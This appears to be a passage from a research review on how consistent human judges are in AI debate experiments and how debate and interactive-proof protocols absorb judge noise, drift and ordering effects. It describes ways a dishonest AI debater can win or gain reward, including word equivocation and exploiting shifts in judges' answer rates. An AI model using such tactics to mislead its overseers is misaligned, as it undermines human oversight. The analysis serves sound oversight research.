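In medicine, Shroff and Vamvourellis cite research in which clinicians ordered fewer cancer screenings and prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics as the working day went on, but Andersson and colleagues published a null result from large-scale healthcare data in 2025. If fatigue pushes clinicians toward the easy option, that option would have to be acting when they prescribe a drug and not acting when they skip a screening. The theory is hard to refute if researchers can decide which option was easy after seeing the results. Patients who come late in the day may also differ from those who come early.

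*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of credit officers at a bank, shows how to deal with that last problem. An electronic system set the order of the loan applications, so the officers couldn't influence it. The researchers also used loan repayments to test whether the riskiness of the applications varied by time of day.

The psychological theory behind much of this work is ego depletion, which holds that effortful choices use up a limited store of self-control. Glöckner reports that when 23 laboratories repeated an ego-depletion experiment with 2,142 participants, they found an effect of d = 0.04, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. This doesn't rule out fatigue among judges, because a day in court may well exhaust people more than a short laboratory task does. But it removes the main reason to expect a large effect before looking at the field data.

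### Watching for rare things

Psychologists have stronger evidence about vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events during a long, dull task. In Norman Mackworth's clock test from the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more of these as the session went on. This differs from the effect of rarity that Lyu and colleagues studied, because the double steps stayed equally rare and only the time spent watching changed.

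Watchers can start to miss more double steps for two reasons. They may become worse at telling a double step from a single one, or more reluctant to report anything because so little happens. False alarms help to distinguish the two, because watchers who have only become more reluctant will also report fewer double steps that never happened.

This would barely lower percentage agreement, because rare answers make up so little of the total. A judge who finds both of the flawed studies in a set of 100 when fresh, but only one when tired, can still give the same answer on 99 of the 100 studies.

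Debate should protect judges from some of this, because the opponent points to the disputed step, so the judge doesn't have to search for it. The protection fails if the evidence needed to settle that step is hard to find in a long document, or if the judge reviews so many obviously sound steps that they stop expecting a bad one.

### Practice changes the standard

Annotators get more experienced as they work, as well as more tired. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people label 30 dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. They then worked through about 174 other dialogues over two weeks before labelling the original 30 again from scratch. On average they kept 65 per cent of their labels for each technique.

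Some of the changes had a clear direction. The annotators used almost the same number of labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but in the second they used "labeling" 46 per cent more often and "liking" 25 per cent less often. The most common substitution was from "liking" to "labeling". Random wavering between the two should have produced about as many switches the other way. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators were replacing broad impressions with more specific categories.

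The annotators worked faster in the second round, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and felt more confident in each answer. But they found the work as a whole more demanding and thought they had done it less well, so neither speed nor confidence reliably shows whether an annotator is tired.

It is less clear whether their judgement improved, because the task has no answer key. Agreement between annotators hardly changed, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.319 to 0.327. Language models given 30 examples from the second round did slightly better than models given the same examples from the first (0.536 against 0.521, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). But the researchers scored the models against labels from the two weeks in between, when the annotators had already gained some practice. The second-round examples may have helped because they reflected the same later standard,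 even if that standard was no better.

Practice may not be the only cause of the shift, because after the first 30 dialogues the annotators also attended a session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. Without a comparison group that waited three weeks and did no labelling, it's hard to say how many of the changed labels were ordinary inconsistency. The experts agreed with themselves more than the other annotators did, with an average alpha of 0.51 against 0.39.

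Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied a longer project in which three students labelled the sentiment of more than 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in successive batches. Agreement between the students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Agreement was also much lower on tweets they had labelled at different times from one another.

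| Time between the first and last annotator's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

These figures can't show that anyone's standards drift from day to day, because they compare different people and none of the students labelled the same tweet twice. The longest gaps were also concentrated in the later batches, when the students had assignments and tests, so longer gaps coincided with heavier workloads and waning interest. The three students labelled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they must have been going through the batches side by side. They couldn't see each other's labels, but they may have talked.

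Abdulmumin and colleagues take longer runs of the same label as a sign that two of the annotators had begun labelling without much thought. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, because the mix of labels in the finished dataset would give runs of about 1.6 even in random order, and a batch with more negative tweets would lengthen them even if the annotators were paying attention. Speed didn't explain the disagreements. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still high, and they labelled the tweets they disagreed about no faster than the others.

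### Random error or a shift in one direction?

Fatigue probably changes relatively few answers. If the judges caused the entire 6-point fall in release rates, it could have come from as few as 6 defendants in 100 getting a different decision. By contrast, Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators changed about a quarter of their labels between two short rounds, without a long day's work in between. Only the parole figures suggest a much larger effect of fatigue, and they come from a single parole system.

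But when fatigue does push judges towards an easy answer, it pushes them all the same way. If the verifier asks only judges at the end of a long session, their answers share the same error and collecting more answers won't remove it, just as when all the judges see the evidence in the same order. Fading attention can also cause a shared error when it makes judges overlook flaws. It adds random error only when judges guess because they realise they have lost track of the argument.

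The change in judges' standards with practice looks larger than the effect of fatigue, although the best evidence for it is one study with 25 annotators. This change can lead judges to use one category more and another less. Asking a question at different times of day would average out the effects of fatigue but not those of practice, because an experienced judge applies the new standard at any time of day.

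## How consistent are human judges in actual debate experiments?

Experiments in which people judge debates mostly measure accuracy. The researchers choose questions with a known answer, give each debater a side and count how often the judge picks the right one. A judge's accuracy only loosely limits how inconsistent they can be. Suppose a judge gets 84 per cent of debates right and would do equally well on a second reading. The two sets of verdicts could be identical, if the judge made the same mistakes both times, or could differ on up to 32 per cent of the debates, if none of the mistakes overlapped.

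### Judges who answered once

The figure of 84 per cent comes from Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, mostly from its debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't, so the judges relied on arguments and short quotations. For comparison, in a setup called consultancy, the judge talked to a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. With human advisers, judges answered 74 per cent of questions correctly.

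Debaters were randomly assigned the answers they defended. They wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns, and the same debater went second in every round. Nobody judged more than one question about a story, because a judge who already knew the plot would depend less on the debaters. This precaution was sensible, but it also meant that no judge answered the same question twice.

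The judges differed in skill. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. Two judges of average accuracy would do that about once in 500 attempts, although picking the best two after seeing the results makes a lucky streak much more likely. The researchers also told judges the right answer after every debate to help them improve. That makes sense in a study of how well debate can work, but it means the judges weren't fixed oracles, because they were still learning.

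Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong, about 24 in all, and recorded the apparent causes. In 38 per cent, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29 per cent, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. A judge might well notice a missed argument on a second reading, but would probably be misled by the same false intuition again. Some mistakes had several causes and nobody judged the debates again, so these figures are only weak evidence of how much of the error was noise and how much would persist.

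In another 25 per cent of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after a single round. Judges could stop whenever they liked, so their verdicts depended partly on how long they let the debate run.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions but had AI models debate them. They hired 30 judges, kept 21 and gave each 47 test questions, each about a different story. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy. The debaters wrote each round simultaneously, and the researchers randomised the position of the answers and which debater defended which. To limit learning, the researchers gave judges no feedback after the initial training.

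Two of the researchers' choices probably made the judges look more consistent than most people would be. They selected judges partly for agreeing with one another, and they used only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. People's repeated judgements are least stable on borderline questions, and the question filter removes many of those.

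The judges' confidence still suggests which verdicts they might reverse. When judges only read a finished transcript, they were at least 75 per cent confident in 65 per cent of their verdicts, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. The overall accuracy implies that only about 77 per cent of the rest were right. If debate judges resemble the fingerprint examiners, most of their reversals would be among these less confident verdicts.

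Khan and colleagues tested the effect of order directly only on AI judges, which read every debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time. For human judges, they randomised the positions. This stops a preference for one position from favouring either side overall, but it doesn't show how many verdicts would change if the debaters swapped places.

### The same question before and after a debate

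Two later studies asked judges for an answer before the debate as well as after it. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease after three rounds in which one AI debater spoke, then the other, then the judge. Because judges could ask questions, two people judging the same claim didn't read the same debate. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

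In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger gain. The debated claims concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each participant judged only one debate, so an earlier debate couldn't influence the verdict. The AI debaters wrote simultaneously, and the researchers prepared a version of each debate with the arguments in each order. Among 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among 80 who had a consultant instead, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

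The published percentages make it possible to work out how many people changed their answers, and in which direction.

| Study and method | Pairs of answers | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 74 | 43 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 79 | 85 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 19 | 4 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 16 | 18 |

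Stable accuracy can hide a lot of inconsistency. In the consultancy rows, accuracy barely moved in either study, yet 37 per cent of answers changed in one and 43 per cent in the other.

In both studies, about a quarter of answers changed after a debate. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators changed their labels about as often after two weeks with no debate, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. It is unclear how many, because neither debate study had a group that answered twice without a debate.

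The direction of the changes gives some evidence of how many came from wavering. If a judge has a fixed chance of giving each answer, changes towards the truth and away from it should be equally common. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, 31 more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which wavering can't easily explain. Wavering could explain up to 86 of the 117 changes, but the true number is probably lower because people remember an answer they gave a few minutes ago.

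Their consultancy data offer a better clue to how consistent judges are. Judges switched from their initial answer in 133 of 223 sessions (60 per cent) when the consultant argued against it, and in 31 of 225 (14 per cent) when the consultant argued for it. Of those 31 switches, 17 were towards the truth and 14 away from it, about what one would expect if the judges were wavering. But judges could also have switched because the consultant argued poorly for their initial answer.

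For Carro and colleagues' debates, the imbalance is stronger evidence than the headline figure. Accuracy started below 50 per cent, so people would have improved on average even if they had ignored the debate and guessed the second time. But guessing would have led about half of the 38 people who started with the right answer to abandon it, and only four did. The researchers recruited about 690 people across all their experiments and kept 507, removing some at random to balance the groups and others because they failed an attention check or rushed. The results therefore exclude the people most likely to answer carelessly.

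Judges' starting beliefs affected their accuracy much more in the study by Carro and colleagues than in the study of debates about COVID-19. After the COVID-19 debates, people with mainstream views were right 71 per cent of the time and sceptics 69 per cent. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who began with a correct general belief about the topic were right 70 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 44 per cent for people who began with a false one. A debater trained to predict the average judge would often be wrong about the latter two groups.

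Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights, and then say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the original claim before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the new claim afterwards. The second figure wasn't reliably above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests; 95 per cent confidence interval from 49 to 67 per cent).

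Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because 58.4 per cent is close to the 57.6 per cent for people asked about the claim they had seen debated. But the interval for the difference is −15 to +13 percentage points, so the benefit could be much smaller on the new claim. That would be a problem in a debate made of many sub-claims. A judge might accept that airlines flew supersonic aircraft when one sub-claim depends on it but deny it when another does, and a dishonest debater could choose which of the two sub-claims to dispute.

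Another part of the same study came closest to asking people for the same verdict twice. After reading a debate and giving an answer, 127 people discussed it in small groups for a few minutes and answered again. Thirteen of them, or 10 per cent, changed their answer, six to the right one and seven to the wrong one. Among 105 people who discussed it with two AI models instead, 15 changed their answer. These rates could overstate how often people would change their answer on their own, because the discussion gave them reasons to change, or understate it, because they had answered only minutes before.

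### Knowing the AI's answer in advance

In a real debate, the judge may already know which answer the AI system would give. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of knowing this in *Confirmation Bias*, though their main experiment didn't include a debate between AI systems. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants rated how likely each of two answers was, saw an AI model's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

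Half the participants also received AI-written suggestions for what to research, which didn't improve their accuracy (73 per cent, against 74 without them). In both groups, confidence in the model's answer rose again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

That reasoning has some merit, since failing to find errors is some evidence that there are none. Someone who weighs evidence correctly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. But averaged over many wrong answers, the log-odds they assign to those answers should fall, and here they rose. This supports the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, although there were only 12 wrong answers.

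Each participant saw the questions in a random order, and the correct answer was A as often as B. But everyone saw the model's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't show how many final answers would have differed without it. Participants also never returned to a question later. Average confidence in the right answer varied much less between people than between questions, with standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.85 on the log-odds scale, but two people with the same average can still disagree about many questions.

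An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues included a very short debate. People who chatted with an AI model and also read one argument for each answer were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people who only chatted with the model and 75 per cent for the model alone.

### Winning through ambiguous words

In early experiments at OpenAI, which Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020, even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the truth. People debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater was honest and the other defended a wrong answer by any means. The team was looking for ways debate fails, so it kept changing the rules instead of collecting comparable verdicts.

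Dishonest debaters often won by using a word in two senses. The prime-counting debate is a simple example. There are four primes up to 10, but a debater claims there are five, because three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first count, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Each count is right on one reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice.

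An honest opponent can explain this trick in a sentence. But in the physics debates, a phrase such as "the displacement due to the iceberg" had so many reasonable meanings that the opponent couldn't distinguish them within the space allowed.

A judge can fall for this without being inconsistent. The two counts are different queries, and a fixed oracle could answer yes to both every time. The meaning of "between" changes from one question to the other, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

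Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, before it could know which count would be attacked. The copy has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, and the opponent can show its answer to the judge, so the debater can no longer choose whichever definition is convenient. Michael and colleagues didn't use cross-examination in their debates. UK AISI suggests testing whether researchers can reproduce its benefit with people, but warns that human debaters can't fully imitate the procedure because it needs snapshots of a debater's mental state.

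The same limitation applies to the judge. A developer can save an AI debater's state and question it again as often as necessary, but nobody can return a human judge to the moment before a persuasive argument. Asking for the judge's view beforehand may change the later verdict, as interim ratings did in the mock trials. Asking someone else replaces the judge with a different oracle. Waiting for the judge to forget the argument takes weeks or months, and their standards may drift in that time.

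### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how often a judge would give the same verdict on the same debate after a long delay, or how often changing the order or wording would reverse the verdict. UK AISI has called for experiments on small perturbations, which would address this gap. It wants them because oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that a small change in the input shouldn't drastically change the result, and researchers may be unable to prove that a protocol is stable.

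A fairly simple experiment could begin to fill the gap. Judges would read finished debates, so that all see the same text. This wouldn't necessarily make them less accurate, since judges in Khan and colleagues' study did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. Two months later, each judge would reread these debates in one of three versions, mixed with new debates.

| Second reading | What changes | What a changed verdict could reflect |
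|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Nothing | Ordinary wavering or drift |
| Reordered | The debaters swap places in every round | The same, plus the effect of order |
| Reworded | "Does the study have a clear flaw?" becomes "Is the study free of clear flaws?" | The same, plus the effect of wording |

A consistent judge would reverse their yes-or-no answer in the reworded version. The debaters would have to write each round simultaneously, as they did for Khan and colleagues, because otherwise swapping their order would put a reply before the argument it answers. Different judges would see different versions of each debate, so that no version gets all the hard cases.

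The exact repeats give a baseline for how often verdicts change when nothing is different. If 35 per cent of verdicts changed after reordering and 30 per cent changed on an exact repeat, order would explain little of the change. Many of the debates should end on borderline questions, which the existing studies mostly left out. Measuring consistency on these questions doesn't require an answer key.

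Suppose 25 per cent of verdicts change on an exact repeat and 35 per cent change after reordering. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent probability takes about 330 pairs of verdicts in each version. Sixty judges who each read ten debates per version would supply 600 pairs per version, which leaves some allowance for the tendency of one judge's verdicts to resemble each other. At 11 minutes per reading, the average session length in the study by Rahman and colleagues, this would take 660 hours, not counting the new debates mixed in. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of judging.

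One judge might waver equally on every debate, while another is certain about some and guesses on the rest. If both repeat 68 per cent of their verdicts on a second reading, two readings can't distinguish them. A third wouldn't help, because both would give the same verdict all three times on 52 per cent of debates. Four independent readings could distinguish them, because the first judge would split two against two on 15 per cent of debates and the second on 24 per cent.

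## Which inconsistencies can a debate protocol absorb?

A verifier can deal with random wavering by asking again. Suppose a judge gives their usual answer to a question 70 per cent of the time, and each answer is an independent draw. The verifier collects n answers and goes with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a wrong majority at no more than

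e^(−2n(0.7 − 0.5)²) = e^(−0.08n).

With 58 answers this is below 1 per cent. The inequality gives a loose bound, and an exact calculation shows that 31 answers are enough. The deterministic protocol could therefore work with this judge if the verifier based its final check on a vote instead of one answer.

Voting requires many answers on borderline steps, which are the ones an opponent would choose to dispute. If the usual answer comes up only 51 per cent of the time, voting needs about 23,000 answers by the same inequality.

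### Answers that go wrong together

The calculation fails if the answers are correlated, for example because one judge gave several of them or because all the judges heard the same side last. If the correlation between any two answers is r, the share of right answers among n has the same variance as it would among n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. For r = 0.2, 58 answers are equivalent by this measure to 4.7 independent ones, and no number of answers is equivalent to more than 5. A majority of five independent answers is wrong 16 per cent of the time.

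The actual error can be higher or lower than 16 per cent, depending on how the correlation arises. Suppose that in one debate in five, a vivid argument comes last and judges give their usual answer only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent in the other debates. The average is still 70 per cent, and the correlation is about 0.19. A panel of 58 gets nearly all the ordinary debates right and nearly all the vivid ones wrong, so its majority is wrong about 20 per cent of the time, and a panel of 5,800 would do no better. But if the vivid argument lowered the rate of usual answers only to 55 per cent, a large enough panel would still reach the usual answer.

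Spreading the answers across sessions helps. If only answers from the same session are correlated, again at 0.2, then 58 answers from 29 sessions of two each give about as much information as 48 independent ones.

### Checking a probability

In the stochastic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where debater A only has to predict how often the judge says yes, the debaters go through the procedure M one step at a time:

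1. A states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is a yes, given the earlier entries it depends on. For steps that don't involve the judge, this is 0 or 1.
2. A and B each name a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is no higher than A's probability, the entry is yes, and otherwise it is no.
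3. B may stop the debate and claim that A's probability is wrong. The verifier then collects many answers to that one question. A loses if the share of yeses differs from A's figure by at least a set tolerance, and otherwise wins.
4. If B never objects, the last entry decides the debate.

The joint draw stops A from stating honest probabilities and then writing down whichever entries suit it. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is truly random.

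This leaves A one way to cheat. B can't object to a stated probability of 0.751 when the true one is 0.750, because no reasonable number of answers would show the difference. In a long procedure, A could shade thousands of probabilities by tiny amounts and change the verdict. The proof therefore needs the verdict not to react too strongly to small changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast one quantity can change as another does. M satisfies it with constant K if, for the judge's oracle O and any other oracle O′,

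|P(M says yes using O) − P(M says yes using O′)| < K × (the largest change in the probability of any one answer).

Suppose M picks one caffeine study at random and outputs whether the judge finds a flaw in it. If the probability of each possible judgment changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of M's output also changes by at most one point, so K is about 1. If instead M outputs yes only when the judge answers yes to all of 100 questions, K is 100. When each yes goes from certain to 99 per cent likely, the chance that M outputs yes falls from 100 to 37 per cent.

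Every procedure satisfies the condition for some K that is at most proportional to its number of steps. But the number of human answers the verifier needs after an objection grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

### How much drift does the tolerance allow?

The published protocol sets d = 150K, a tolerance of 1/(4d) and a sample of 192d² ln 100 answers. For K = 1, d is 150, the tolerance is 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points) and the sample is about 20 million answers to a single question. With these settings, an honest A wins at least 60 per cent of the time when its claim is true, and a dishonest A wins at most 40 per cent of the time when its claim is false. Repeating the whole debate and taking the majority result can widen this gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, 231 repetitions would bring the error below 1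 per cent, but only if the judges' errors are independent from one debate to the next.

Independent noise in the judges' answers does no harm here, however large it is, because the sample averages it out, but a change in their probability of saying yes can. Suppose an honest A learns during training that judges say yes to a question 75 per cent of the time, and by the time of the check they say yes 74 per cent of the time. With 20 million answers, the verifier's estimate will be within a few hundredths of a point of 74. This differs from A's figure by about six times the tolerance of 1/600, so A loses the challenged step even though its prediction was correct when it learned it. Collecting more answers only makes the loss more certain. Any shift clearly larger than the tolerance has the same effect. A shift can also let a dishonest A win the step, if it moves the judges' probability close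 to a figure that B rightly challenged.

Many effects in the psychological evidence are much larger than this tolerance. In Kern and colleagues' tweet experiment, reversing the order of the two blocks of questions changed the share of tweets labelled offensive by 4.6 percentage points, about 28 times the tolerance.

The sample of 20 million is larger than necessary, because the proof's constants are not the best possible. The version of the theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants. The written proof uses a looser inequality than Hoeffding's, and switching to Hoeffding's would cut the sample to about 3.3 million with the same tolerance. Widening the tolerance from 1/600 to 1/60 would then cut it to about 33,000, and the same proof would still give an honest A at least a 57 per cent chance of winning and a dishonest one at most 46 per cent. That is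 still far too many people to ask about one caffeine study, and a tolerance of 1.7 percentage points is still too small to absorb the shift in the tweet experiment.

### Conclusions that survive some wrong answers

A procedure can also be built so that a few changed answers don't matter. Li and colleagues use an example in which a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose the judge decides whether each of 99 papers supports the claim. The table shows how often the overall result would change if the judge went through the papers again, for a clear majority and for the narrowest possible one.

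| First reading | Each answer has a 25 per cent chance of changing | Each yes has a 25 per cent chance of becoming a no, and no answer changes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 66 yes, 33 no | About 3 per cent | About half the time |
| 50 yes, 49 no | About 48 per cent | Almost always |

Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators changed about a quarter of their labels, so the rate is plausible. Changes in both directions largely cancel, and the clear majority remains. But when a stricter standard pushes all the changes in one direction, even a two-to-one majority becomes an even split, although fewer answers have changed in total.

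If the judge is certain about every paper, the Lipschitz constant K is about 2.8 for the vote of 66 to 33 and 50 for the vote of 50 to 49. With the published constants, the narrow vote would increase the number of answers sampled after an objection from 20 million to about 50 billion.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) base a proof system on this kind of resilience in *How to Avoid Debate*. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same on every input when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. One changed answer can alter many later questions if those questions depend on it, but the definition counts only the answer that changed. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes would overturn doesn't mean much.

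Their protocols use a single AI system, the prover, which tries to convince the verifier without an opponent. This suits developers who doubt that two debaters will be equally able or that either will be honest. In the simplest version, which protects against provers with realistic computing power, the prover writes out every question and answer and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't alter the list later. It then proves that the computation accepts if those answers are right. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the judge those questions. If any of the judge's answers differs from the prover's, the verifier rejects the claim.

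For ε = 5 per cent, the verifier checks 40 answers, whether the list contains a thousand or a million. If more than 5 per cent of the list is wrong, the chance that all 40 checks miss the errors is below 14 per cent. If 5 per cent or less is wrong, correcting the errors wouldn't change the result. The vote of 66 to 33 would keep its majority if 16 yeses became noes, so about 13 checks would be enough. Random checking doesn't help with the vote of 50 to 49, because changing a single yes to a no would reverse the result.

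Robustness protects the result from wrong answers on the prover's list, but not an honest prover from a judge who answers a spot-check inconsistently. Suppose every entry is the judge's usual answer, and the judge gives that answer 98 per cent of the time. The chance that all 40 spot-checks match is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent, so the verifier rejects more than half of the true claims. At 90 per cent consistency, it rejects nearly all of them. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but setting that limit would require knowing how many to expect from noise alone, and the published proof doesn't cover such a rule.

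Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks might be made robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to turn this idea into a theorem and which real oversight tasks are robust.

### Finding a false sub-claim

Li and colleagues use a similar idea in a debate between two systems, Alice and Bob. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob picks one, Alice breaks that down, and after a fixed number of levels the judge answers the last question. Bob may not be able to tell which sub-claims are false, but he can pick one at random. Whether that works depends on how narrow Alice's majority is.

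If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim and the claim is false, at most 49 of them do. At least 17 of her 66 are therefore wrongly counted, and Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding one by picking at random. If she says that 50 papers support the claim, a single wrongly counted paper is enough to make the claim false, and Bob's chance may be only one in 50. The protocol handles this by letting Bob object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses at once if he is right.

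The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which comes from the theory of computation. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the result if they were all reversed together. ρ is the smallest total weight the answers can have if each weight is zero or more and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

In the vote of 66 to 33, every sensitive block contains at least 17 yeses. A weight of 1/17 on each yes is enough, so ρ = 66/17, or about 4. In the vote of 50 to 49, each yes is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50. An argument that fails if any one of its n steps fails has ρ = n.

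Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. When Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would change the result. The weights in that block sum to at least 1, and all the weights together sum to ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he reaches a false final sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

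With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one debate in 64, so 293 debates would catch a false claim with 99 per cent probability, whereas checking every final sub-claim would take 970,299 checks. Li and colleagues also prove that ρ^d is the right order of magnitude for any protocol limited to asking the judge questions.

Prover-estimator debate, the earlier protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, depends on the same quantity, called stability there. Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's sub-claims, and Alice picks one she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Her decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the result has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

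The errors may depend on each other in any way. For example, if a random 17 of the 66 yeses are wrong in every vote, each yes has a 26 per cent chance of being wrong, but the result is always wrong, about four times as often as any single yes. The Lipschitz condition assumes that answers vary independently, which is why its constant for the same vote is only 2.8. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability using conditional probabilities, which broke the main proof. The July 2026 version instead uses each answer's overall chance of being wrong.

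The guarantee that an honest Alice can win requires her argument to be stable. If it is unstable, Bob could be badly wrong about her claim yet keep all his probabilities consistent by shifting each sub-claim's probability only slightly. An honest Bob is still guaranteed to be able to win on average when the argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects a true claim if Alice can defend it only with an unstable argument.

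Both groups argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That is reasonable for a vote over published studies. But some true claims depend on every step of their argument, as in a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require computer-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the fuzzier ones. Such proofs wouldn't help with a plan that works only if ten separate human judgements are all correct.

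### The judge's final answer

In both debates, stability protects the result from errors in what the debaters say about the sub-claims. Each debate still ends with the judge answering one question, and the theorems treat that answer as fixed.

Suppose the judge departs from their usual answer 1 per cent of the time. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob needs 293 debates to be reasonably sure of catching a lie. If one loss is enough to reject the claim, an honest Alice has to win all 293, and she does so only about 5 per cent of the time.

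Training on the average result tolerates more inconsistency. Suppose the judge departs from the usual answer 5 per cent of the time on every question. An honest Alice then loses 5 per cent of debates. A dishonest one loses at least 6.4 per cent, because in at least one debate in 64 the final sub-claim is false and the judge usually notices. Honesty still has the advantage, but the difference is small and takes many debates to detect. The advantage also depends on the noise being equal across questions. If an opponent can steer an honest Alice towards questions on which the judge departs from the usual answer 20 per cent of the time, she will lose more often than a dishonest Alice does against an honest opponent.

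In prover-estimator debate, Alice's score in the last round is the difference between the judge's answer (1 or 0) and Bob's probability, counted as positive if it goes in the direction she predicted and negative otherwise. Random variation in the answer therefore averages out over many debates, but a shift in the judge's chance of saying yes does not. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice earns at most 1/256 for giving the right answer to the original question. If the judge's chance of saying yes has moved by 0.4 percentage points since Bob learned it, and Alice knows which way, she can earn as much on average from the last question alone, whether or not her original answer was right.

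| Result | Errors it covers | What it needs from the judge at the final check |
|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, stochastic protocol | Independent noise in the judge's answers, and small errors in A's stated probabilities | The same probability of yes as when A learned it |
| Chen and colleagues, robust computation | A small fraction of wrong answers on the prover's list | The predicted answer on every spot-check |
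| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover-estimator debate | Bob's uncertainty about sub-claims, even when his errors are correlated | A fixed answer |
| Li and colleagues | Alice's false sub-claims, even when Bob can't identify them | A fixed answer |

### People who make mistakes while checking

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, account for the human's mistakes in their theorem. In their setting, one language model defends a claim and a person tests it through a series of small checks, so it isn't a debate. In their running example, the model has written a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement (for example, that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap), picks one at random and checks it against the records.

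Three numbers describe each check. A false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability of at most q. The person executes the check correctly with probability of at least c. When the claim is true, an honest model gives an adequate answer with probability of at least a. Since a false claim fails whenever the check would expose it and the person does it properly, its chance of passing is at most

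q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

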